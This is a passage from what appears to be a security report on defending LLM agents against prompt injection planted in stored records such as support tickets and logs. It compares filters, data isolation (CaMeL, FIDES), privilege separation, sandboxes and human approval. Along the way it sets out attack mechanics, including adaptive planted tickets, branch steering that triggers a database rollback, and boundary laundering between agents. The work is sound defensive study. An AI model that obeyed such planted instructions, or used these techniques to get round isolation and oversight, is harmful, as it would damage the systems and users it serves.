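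Learning from earlier queries, however, raises an attacker's chance of success. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker succeeded more often when it could see the result of each query before making the next than when it made the same number of separate tries. The Gemini 4 Argon results also fit this pattern. If the swarm had kept up the pace of its first 150 queries, it would have broken about 26% of the scenarios by the 320th, but it broke 34%. With only 100 scenarios, random variation may explain part of the difference.

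A stranger who files a ticket normally learns little from the result, unless the agent replies with details, as IBM's bug-fixing assistant did. Conartist suggests that this protection is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can learn beforehand on a copy of the agent. Ten customers who appear to report the same fault are also more persuasive than one, so the tenth planted ticket may be more likely to succeed than the first.

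An instruction planted in a stored record can reach the model more than once without further work from the attacker. If the nightly review rereads every open ticket, a planted ticket that failed on Monday goes back into the prompt on Tuesday, next to different tickets and perhaps with a different model. A model's output also varies somewhat from run to run, so a model that refused the instruction on Monday may follow it on Tuesday.

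### Screening at write time and at read time

A company can screen a ticket when the form saves it, when the agent loads it, or both. Screening at write time happens once per record, keeps planted text away from everything that might read the table later, and lets staff look at a suspicious ticket before any agent does. But the filter has to judge the ticket without knowing which agent will read it or for what task. If the form openly rejects flagged tickets, attackers can learn which wordings pass. The company gives away less if it accepts flagged tickets with the usual message and holds them back without telling the sender.

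*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses its own logs to retrain its classifier on new attacks. The retrained classifier protects only against text it screens, so a company that checks tickets only on arrival has to rescan all its stored tickets after each update, including closed ones if an agent ever searches them for similar faults.

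Screening records at read time applies the current filter to old and new ones alike. It also covers tickets edited after the first check and text that bypassed that check, as in Trend Micro's example of a ticket that skipped screening because it was already marked open. On XSPI-Bench, the best guardrail caught more attacks in the later session than in the first, though still a minority. Ahmed and colleagues' framework added a median of about 61 milliseconds per query. Even running it separately on each of forty tickets would add only about two and a half seconds to the nightly review.

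A filter also has to check the channel that carries the planted instructions. Ahmed and colleagues list support tickets among the ways to poison a chatbot's documents, and point out that a filter on the user's typed input never inspects the documents the system retrieves. In the ticket review, the "user" is a scheduled job that submits the same harmless request every night. A filter on that request would classify it correctly each time but miss every planted ticket.

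### The case for filters anyway

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attackers, who probably account for most attempts. Ahmed and colleagues' three-layer framework screens the user's input, labels the source of each part of the prompt and checks the answer. It reduced attack success from 71.4% to 11.3% on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about nine on average instead of one or two. Those models are old and the tests did not include an attacker like Nasr and colleagues' search program, so the gain against a determined opponent is probably smaller.

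Filing nine tickets takes little more effort than filing two, but each one is another chance for the attacker to be noticed. A classifier that catches only 36% of planted texts, about the best rate on XSPI-Bench, would miss all of ten independent attempts about 1% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore help the defender here, unless the attacker has already rehearsed against the same classifier. Someone must also read the alert and stop the agent before a later ticket succeeds, which won't happen if the review runs unattended at night. Holding back the whole batch whenever one ticket is flagged would give someone time to respond, but it would also let a prankster delay everyone's support.

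Ahmed and colleagues' framework wrongly flagged 4.8% of benign inputs. At forty tickets a night, that would mean about 700 false alarms a year. If one ticket in a thousand were planted and the filter caught 90% of those, staff would see about 13 real attacks alongside them, so fewer than 2% of the alerts would be genuine. Staff who find nothing in fifty alerts will read the next one less carefully. Raising the threshold would make a larger share of the alerts genuine, but would also let through more of the carefully worded planted tickets.

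## Keeping record text away from the agent that acts

Data isolation treats every ticket as a possible attack, so unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on detecting which tickets are malicious. Text from a record may fill in values, such as a product name or the body of a summary, but it may not determine which actions a privileged agent takes. If this restriction holds, it covers even planted text that no classifier would flag and no model would refuse.

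*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. Filters can't guarantee this because they can misclassify text. When Pasquini and colleagues ran three detectors on the log attack that produced false diagnoses, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted text, and DataSentinel flagged 15% of it.

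Delimiters can't guarantee protection, because nothing forces the model to treat marked text as data. Data isolation uses ordinary software outside the model to limit what record text can affect, so the limit should still hold when the model is fooled.

### One model reads, another acts

The simplest general design uses two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model, which takes the user's instructions and has the tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

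1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model sees only the name, and requests a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

Planted text in the email can ruin the summary, but the model with the tools never reads the email or the summary. Willison makes one exception, which is that the quarantined model may pass on an answer from a fixed list, because the controller can check the answer against the list.

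Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues later described six patterns, including this one. They differ in how much a planted record can still change.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if the text is in a record |
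| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | The arguments of those calls, such as an email's body |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each record and returns a restricted answer | The answer for its own record |
| Dual model | The privileged model handles untrusted values only by name | The values themselves |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the data | The values the program handles |
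| Context minimisation | The system drops the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Records that remain in the prompt; the pattern mainly guards against hostile users |

A fixed list of tool calls is weak protection when the tools are general. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text can't add a third command, but it might still get the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The design has to protect important arguments as well as the choice of tool.

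One of the paper's case studies is an agent that answers questions from a database. In the secure version, the agent writes a query and a program to analyse the results, but no model reads those results, so text planted in the database can't influence one. This also means the agent can't use the results to decide whether it needs another query, an ability that is much of what makes such agents useful.

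### Tracking where values came from

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. Under the dual-model pattern, the privileged model never reads the notes. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and planted text in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

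Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, identified this gap in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) accepts the criticism and explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before anything has read the untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Bob's address came from the notes, so a policy can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

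Someone has to write those policies and keep them up to date, and a user who sees too many approval requests will start to approve everything. The tracking also has gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as error handling, make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow, and it recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure found by Garby and colleagues, in which a value can keep its trusted tag even though an untrusted condition determined it.

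FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the agent plan step by step instead of fixing a program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label for integrity, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and another for confidentiality. Anything derived from several inputs takes the least trusted label among them:

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U

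where ⊔ means "combined with". When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the current prompt, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can hand the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then the whole prompt becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential tool calls from that point on. This comes close to the rule that an agent reading a stranger's words should have only the stranger's rights.

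FIDES can also consider the form of an answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among k options at most log₂ k bits, while free text has no such limit. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text affect an action, because one bit cannot contain an instruction.

### The nightly review, rebuilt

The ticket reviewer can use the same ideas. Its agent still has a shell, but the company now labels as untrusted every column that the public form fills in. The harness replaces the contents of those columns with placeholder names before the agent sees the query result.

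For each ticket, the agent queries a quarantined model to find out whether the ticket reports a fault, which of six services it concerns, and whether its urgency is low, normal or high. The quarantined model reads one ticket at a time, and the harness rejects any answer that isn't one of the allowed options. The quarantined model also writes a short summary, which the harness inserts into the staff report without showing it to the agent. If a ticket reports a fault, the agent runs a standard health check on the service.

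Suppose ticket 17 contains planted text worded as a note from the company's engineers.

| Item | Where it comes from | What the agent with the shell sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket number | The database | 17 |
| Time received | The database | 02:14 |
| Description | The public form | DESCRIPTION-17, untrusted |
| Fault reported? | The quarantined model | Yes |
| Service | The quarantined model | Payment page |
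| Urgency | The quarantined model | High |
| Summary for staff | The quarantined model | SUMMARY-17, untrusted |

The attacker may control all three answers, which gives 2 × 6 × 3 = 36 combinations, or about five bits of information. The planted text can push its own ticket to the top of the report and cause an unnecessary health check. It can't supply a command, and it can't change the answers for the other 39 tickets, because a separate run of the quarantined model reads each one.

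The summary is still free text that the attacker can influence, and it may mislead the staff who read it. Willison warns that links and images in such output can carry private data to an outsider. Here the quarantined model receives only the attacker's own ticket, so it has nothing private to leak, but the company should still remove links that staff might click.

This separation loses detail. A customer may mention an error code that would lead an engineer to the right log file, but the agent with the shell will never receive it. The company could add the code as another answer with a strict format. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest something similar for coding agents, which would receive a formal description of outside software, with names of at most 30 characters, instead of its documentation.

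### What isolation costs

Costa and colleagues measured both security and task completion for GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The completion rates in the table are simple averages over the four environments, from runs without attacks.

| Design | Successful injections | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
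| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| Untrusted tool results hidden, no way to query or open them | 0 | 47% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

Without policy checks, FIDES let 21 injections through because the agent could open a hidden variable and continue as before. The guarantee therefore depends on the check before each tool call. With these checks enabled, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under similar checks, and 16 points more when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model.

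The injection counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored, including attacks that changed what the agent wrote without changing what it did or leaking confidential data. This exclusion is reasonable for a test of control over actions, but a distorted summary is harmful when staff rely on the ticket reviewer's report.

CaMeL reduces task success less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrating agent divides among specialist agents. Putting CaMeL on every agent cut task success by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a program before it saw the data. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find the requested records and returned those for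 a different machine or date range, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

The same team found that the strongest models hardly needed CaMeL to pass a standard security test. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks adapted from AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers do much better against strong models, so a score of zero mostly shows that the software has no obvious holes. The main argument for isolation is structural and doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

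### Neutral names in place of outsiders' text

The rebuilt ticket reviewer still has to investigate faults, which means reading logs that also contain strangers' words. Hiding whole log entries would leave it with little to diagnose. Pasquini and colleagues designed AIOpsShield to remove only the parts an outsider could have written, and it relies on three properties of telemetry:

- Software produces a fixed set of log, metric and trace formats, which a defender can list before deployment.
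- Most entries have a regular structure, so a program can split them into fields.
- Text from users seldom helps to diagnose a fault, so an agent can usually work without it.

AIOpsShield is set up before the agent starts work. A crawler explores the application and lists the places that accept input, and engineers can add any it missed. A second program then sends requests with a unique test string in each of these places. AIOpsShield collects all the telemetry and searches it for the string, including versions with different capitalization or in a common text encoding. An outsider can write to any field where the string turns up.

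AIOpsShield next derives a template for each kind of affected entry. It uses a fixed procedure for entries in a strict format such as JSON. For looser text, a language model writes a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the variable parts. To keep the pattern from missing real attacks, the system replaces the test string with five random strings drawn from all printable characters and requires one pattern to match all five versions. If the pattern fails, the model gets an error message and tries again. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the results.

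The three demonstration applications needed 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield matches each entry against the templates and replaces the outsider's text with a neutral name. For example, if a login fails under a username containing a false diagnosis, the agent sees a failed login by "User#12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Human engineers keep access to the original logs.

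When the team reran its attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. However, the defence found the writable fields with the same crawler and request generator that the attack used. The rerun therefore shows that the templates work on the fields they cover, but gives little evidence of how well the defence would stop an attacker who finds a field that the set-up missed.

Coverage could fail if the test requests never trigger a rare error, an application writes free-form messages that no template fits, or a software update adds a new log entry. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage because the company can read its own source code and an outsider usually can't. That seems right only if someone repeats the set-up after each update, and it seems to apply better to software the company wrote than to open-source components.

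AIOpsShield caused little loss of usefulness in the one test that measured it. On 12 fault-finding tasks with three attempts each, an agent succeeded 18 times without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it. But the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't reveal a loss. The faults were wrongly set network ports and a missing database user, which are unrelated to what visitors type. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed the payment page, AIOpsShield would remove the text the agent needs to find the fault.

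The same problem rules out this approach for the tickets themselves. A log entry is still useful without the visitor's words, but a ticket contains little else.

### Labels that survive storage

All of these designs depend on knowing which text is untrusted, and stored text gives a system many chances to forget. In the formal model behind FIDES, a tool that writes to storage also passes on a label:

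label of saved item = label of the call ⊔ labels of its arguments ⊔ labels of everything the tool read

Under this rule, a summary of a stranger's ticket would still be marked as untrusted when an agent retrieved it a month later. Costa and colleagues attached labels when a tool read the data, so their experiments didn't test whether labels persist in a real database.

Only the public form writes to the original ticket's description column, so the harness can label the whole column. Copies of that text are harder to label. An engineer may paste the customer's explanation into a field for staff notes, or the agent may save its own summary, which puts the customer's claims in a field that the company treats as trusted.

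*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls one form of this failure "authority collapse". It happens when an agent saves a claim to memory without the source information that limited what the claim could justify. The paper's test uses pairs of histories that contain the same claim from sources with different authority. If the two resulting memories allow the same later actions, the difference in authority has been lost.

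*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports authority collapse in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. But a model has to predict those labels from text that may contain an attack, so attackers can target the labelling step too.

Copying text between agents causes a similar failure. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One queried a database, one sent messages, and an orchestrator directed both. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained planted text about emailing the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent followed their original programs. However, the orchestrator included the summary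 in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as its user's instructions. As a result, the messaging agent's program included an extra step that emailed the data to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that if agents can put tool results into each other's instructions, any system of two or more agents with an untrusted data source permits it, even if each agent is secure alone. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends each request through separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

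Across five models with 949 attack cases each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The roughly nine attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent all crossed from one agent to another in this way. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points, and it covers only agents that call one another directly in a fixed hierarchy. Protecting agents that communicate through shared storage, such as a ticket table, remains an open problem.

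Labels can also spread too far. If an agent summarises thirty trusted notes and one untrusted ticket, the strict rule makes the entire summary untrusted. After a few months, most of the agent's memory may be unusable for consequential tasks. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or recording a source for each claim.

The label must also be stored where an attacker can't write, because an attacker can plant a line in a ticket that names the engineering team as its author. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this weakness by linking each piece of data to the tool call that returned it.

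Shah and Kathrotia built software to make lost labels visible. It writes a tamper-evident record whenever content moves between an agent's prompt, history, memory and environment. In 120 runs with deliberate faults, it detected 98.3% of the faults, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. When they removed the links between each item and its sources, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. They designed both the faults and the records used to detect them, so the software would probably do worse on failures nobody anticipated. Each record typically adds less than a tenth of a millisecond of delay.

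### When the agent has to act on what the record says

Data isolation works best when a sound plan can be written without reading the record, but a reviewer often has to read the record first. Costa and colleagues call a task "data dependent" if the right actions depend on what the data contains. By their classification, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data dependent. The share ranges from 5% in the office environment to 44% in banking, where many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of those banking actions by design. Diagnosing faults from tickets is probably more like the banking tasks than the office ones. Pasquini and colleagues also doubt that defences based on policies or expected behaviour suit work as open-ended as incident response.

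A developer can write the possible decisions into the plan as branches, but the record then determines which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". CaMeL's guarantee permits it because the untrusted text only selects a branch already in the plan.

The ticket that falsely blames the last database update for the payment fault could still succeed this way. The quarantined model correctly returns the claimed cause as "recent update", one of four permitted answers, and the plan's branch for that answer restores the old, insecure version. The planted text never reaches the privileged model and every label is correct, but the two bits of information in the answer are enough to trigger the rollback.

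This is a serious limit, and better labels won't remove it. But isolation still leaves the attacker with far fewer options. A planted ticket that might otherwise lead to anything the agent's tools allow can only affect which branch the agent takes, and every branch was written before the ticket was read. An engineer can review each branch by assuming an attacker will trigger it. A health check is clearly safe under that assumption. Restoring an old version of the database isn't, so the plan should require more than a ticket before doing it, whatever further limits the company puts on the agent's tools and accounts.

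The extra evidence has to test the claimed cause, because an outsider can produce real symptoms, as Pasquini and colleagues did with their failed requests. A rise in errors would therefore not confirm the ticket's claim about the database. Running the same payment on a test copy, first with the old version and then with the new one, would test that claim.

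## Limiting what the reading agent and its code can do

In the rebuilt ticket review, the agent with the shell no longer sees the customers' sentences. But if a label gets lost, or an engineer connects a new data source without labelling it, an agent that can run commands and open the customer table will again be reading a stranger's text. The company should assume that somebody will eventually fool the reading agent, and limit the damage in advance by taking powers away from it.

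Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. For agents, Chu adds that the permissions should fit the current task and expire when it ends. Privilege separation means dividing a system so that the part that reads untrusted text has few permissions. An agent that both reads tickets and repairs servers needs broad permissions, no matter how carefully an administrator limits them. If the company splits the work between two agents, each needs fewer permissions.

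OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, proposes measuring the remaining risk by an agent's "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing it can bring about before a person or an independent check has to make another decision. For the original ticket reviewer, that is anything the shell's account can do.

### One agent reads and another acts

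Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much a split helps. They used a public collection of attacks in which a planted email tries to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Of 22,899 different attacks, 649 (about 2.8%) worked on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. Cheng and Tsao then tried those 649 on three other designs.

In the split designs, a reader agent read the emails, and its only tool saved a summary. An actor agent could send email but saw only what the reader had saved. Some designs also required a fixed format, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary and any action items.

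| Design | Successful attacks, out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent with a fixed format | 92 (14.2%) |
| Reader and actor, no fixed format | 2 (0.3%) |
| Reader and actor with a fixed format | 0 |

Splitting the work between two agents accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks, but the test was easy for the defense. All 649 attacks had succeeded against a single agent, and Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to survive a summary and then manipulate a second agent. A model's output also varies between runs, so some of the 649 would probably have failed if repeated on the original agent.

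In the full design, 63.7% of the reader's summaries still contained material from the attack. A pattern check was set only to record such material, so those summaries still reached the actor. The actor didn't act on them, but that depended on the model's behaviour, because the summary and action-item fields held free text. The design firmly guarantees only that the reader can't send email, whatever it reads, because it has no tool for sending. Protecting the actor as firmly would require limiting the fields to values from a fixed list.

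### The ticket review with fewer powers

The company can now take the shell away from the main review altogether and divide the job into three parts.

The reader is the quarantined model from the earlier redesign. It has no tools. For each ticket, it answers the same three questions by choosing from fixed lists, and it writes a summary that goes only into the staff report.

The dispatcher is ordinary software with no model in it. It checks the three answers and can then only set the ticket's priority, run a standard health check on one service, or open a case for an engineer. Its database role can read new tickets and change the priority column, but it can't start programs on the database server, read the server's files, or open the customer table.

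When a health check fails, a diagnostic agent examines the logs. It may write and run short analysis programs, but only in a sandbox that the harness creates for that case and destroys afterwards. The sandbox holds a copy of the relevant logs but no passwords or customer records. Programs in the sandbox can't connect to anything outside it, and the agent's only output is a report to an engineer.

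| Measure | Condition for code execution that it removes | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The reader has no tools | The reader's text can't reach an execution point | Distort the answers about their own ticket and mislead staff through the summary |
| Only fixed answers reach the dispatcher | The attacker's sentences don't load into the part that acts | Choose among the permitted answers |
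| The dispatcher has three actions | No text chosen by a model runs as code there | Cause needless health checks and false cases |
| The database role can't start programs | The database stops being an execution point | Move their own ticket up the queue |
| Generated code runs in a disposable sandbox | The execution point no longer has rights worth having | Run code in the sandbox and falsify the diagnosis |

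The diagnostic agent is the only place an outsider's program might still run, because the logs can contain outsiders' text that the company failed to remove. The program would have nothing to steal and no way to send data out. It could still give the engineer false results, and a flaw in the sandbox software could let it escape.

Restricting the database role is the easiest of these measures. Query checks can fail, and Langroid's developers had to repair theirs twice, but a role without the special privileges can't carry out a harmful query that gets past them. The role must also limit access to data, because the ticket in TrendAI's experiment encrypted every customer's email address without running a program.

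These restrictions don't stop someone from triggering a thousand health checks by filing a thousand tickets, so the dispatcher also needs a nightly limit and a minimum wait between checks on the same service.

### Sandboxes, secrets and outbound traffic

After breaking into IBM's bug-fixing assistant and chatbot platform, Eykholt and colleagues recommended that developers treat any code an agent runs as untrusted. They group their recommended controls into sandboxing, access control, checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, and logging.

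Their sandbox adds further restrictions to a container. The code should run under an account with few rights, and the operating system's kernel should restrict which files and system functions it can use. Developers should remove unneeded tools and secrets from the container and allow outbound connections only to listed destinations. In the team's tests, the reverse shell depended on an open outbound connection. On the chatbot platform, the container held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also remained after a container had supposedly been removed, so one user might have been able to read another's.

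Eykholt and colleagues consider ordinary access-control roles too coarse, because a role sets what an agent may do in general and planted text can change what it does within a particular task. They recommend rules that also consider who started the task, who owns the repository, how sensitive the data are and which tool is making the request. Under such a rule, a job started for one repository could not have opened the stored copies of all the others.

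Filters that screen inputs for injections can miss some of them. Checks on the structure of a tool call are more dependable because a program can tell for certain, for example, whether an argument is one of six allowed service names. Logging lets investigators reconstruct an attack but doesn't stop it, and the logs must include the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as ordinary server activity.

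GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the design of GitHub Agentic Workflows. The agent runs in its own container behind a firewall, and the credentials stay outside the container. A proxy holds the key for the language model and adds it to the agent's requests. A gateway does the same for MCP servers. The agent can see the host machine's files but can't change them, and empty folders hide some of the locations it doesn't need to see.

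The agent can't write to GitHub either. It submits requests, which ordinary software checks after the agent has finished. The software discards kinds of update the workflow's author didn't permit, enforces a limit such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as links. Separate jobs with their own permissions then carry out the remaining requests, according to GitHub's documentation for this feature, *Safe Outputs*.

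GitHub built these checks to stop a fooled agent from, for example, flooding a project with pointless issues. Data can still leak if the agent is allowed to read private material and its output is public, as in Noma's GitLost demonstration. In March 2026, GitHub was planning further controls based on who wrote the data and whether it is public or private. Its post describes the design but gives no attack success rates.

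Limits on outbound traffic have a similar gap, because data can still leave through a permitted destination, such as a public site the sandbox may post to. OpenAI also warns against combining a shell with unrestricted outbound traffic, because the shell can then get around controls on other tools.

### A short list of actions instead of a filter on commands

A company may want its agent to do more than check a service. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, published a design for agents that respond to security alerts, where the logs come partly from the attackers. The model never writes a command:

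1. The model reads an incident and recommends an action from a list of six. It can block an internet address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account or run a script from a prepared template.
2. Software confirms that the action is on the list and that its argument has the right form, such as a valid internet address.
3. The software puts the argument into a ready-made command for the machine's operating system.
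4. It checks the finished command for unapproved programs and for characters that have a special meaning to a shell.
5. A small program on the affected machine runs the command.

The team simulated three kinds of attack, which produced 54 alerts and 41 recommended actions. For password guessing, the model correctly recommended blocking the attacker's address 36 times, including after an alert that contained planted text. For a malicious program, it recommended stopping a process but named the wrong target, in a form that the argument check rejects. For a misused account, it recommended blocking an address four times but never disabling the account.

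This is modest evidence. The system ran in a mode that requires a person to approve every action, and none of the 41 actions ran. The design kept the model's mistakes within the list, but the test was mostly about mistakes and included little planted text meant to influence the choice of action. The team also tested a filter in front of the model, which raised the share of 200 malicious log texts detected from 25.0% to 94.5% but increased the median time per call from 0.3 to 14 seconds.

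The argument check tests only the form of an argument. An attacker who can write a log entry might put a major customer's address in it, and the address would pass the check, so the system could block that customer. Koutidis and colleagues list this kind of self-inflicted outage among the attacker's goals. The company would also need a list of addresses that the system must never block, and similar lists for processes, files and accounts.

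A short list of actions works differently from the command filters that failed in MS-Agent and IBM's assistant. In those systems, the model wrote a command and a program then inspected the text. Such a program has to predict what a shell will do with any string a model could write. Shells offer many ways to express one operation, so a single oversight is enough to let a harmful command through. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI found such gaps in all but one of the agents it surveyed. When engineers write the commands in advance, the outsider can influence only which one runs and with what argument. Recognising a valid argument, such as an internet address, is much easier than recognising every dangerous shell command.

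But the entries have to be complete actions, unlike the general-purpose utilities on the permitted list of IBM's assistant. Their arguments also need care, as the city name in Semantic Kernel's hotel search showed.

### The Rule of Two and separate teams

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick test for a whole design. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy input.
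- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these three properties in one session. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. Meta based this rule partly on a similar one for Google's Chromium browser project.

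An agent may have any two of the three properties. A travel assistant may read the web and hold a customer's private details (A and B) if a person confirms each booking. A research assistant may read the web and fill in forms (A and C) if it runs in a browser without access to the user's accounts. A coding agent may change production systems (B and C) if a filter keeps out data from untrusted authors. The original ticket reviewer had all three properties and ran unsupervised at night, so it failed the test.

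The rule is a good first check, but it can miss attacks that pass through stored text. If one session reads tickets and saves notes, and a second reads those notes and repairs servers, each session might satisfy the rule on its own. But the notes can carry a stranger's text into the session that repairs servers. Meta's coding agent avoids this only because its filter tracks who wrote each piece of data, so for stored records the rule is only as reliable as the provenance labels it depends on.

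Property C is also very broad. Setting a ticket's priority changes something, so on a strict reading a person would have to approve every priority set by an agent that reads tickets and can access private data. A company will have to judge which changes matter. Meta acknowledges that the details are difficult and presents the rule as an addition to least privilege. The rule also doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's answer.

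Developers should apply the Rule of Two to a whole team of agents, because testing one agent at a time misses the agents it can call, such as the one recruited in the ServiceNow attack. For the same reason, AppOmni recommends small teams, each containing only the agents that one task needs, so that a fooled agent can do no more than its team can. AppOmni doesn't claim that this removes the risk, and a team that needs a powerful agent still has one. OpenAI warns of a similar problem with tools, where access to sensitive data and permission to send messages may each look reasonable when reviewed separately but create a leak together.

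### When a person has to approve

AppOmni recommends running powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email, only after a person has reviewed the action. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM concluded that user approval is not a reliable security boundary. These positions conflict less than they seem to. AppOmni's recommendation concerns one specific action, which the reviewer sees before it happens. Eykholt and colleagues were criticising a tag that covered an entire task, applied by someone who couldn't see the hidden text the agent would read.

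Asking people to approve single actions has had mixed results in testing. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from a simulated agent. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from a set of invoices. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the detailed rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

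Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
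| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts, however they were arranged. The gain from rearranging them is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the test were attacks. Real reviewers see attacks much less often and would probably be less alert.

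In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to decide on every action themselves approved 40.3% of these seven. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed all seven to the participants, who approved 46.1%.

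A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. The agent overreached without any planted text, but an action suggested by a planted ticket could look just as helpful.

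People also tire of being asked for approval. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals would take almost two hours. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged files, found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired.

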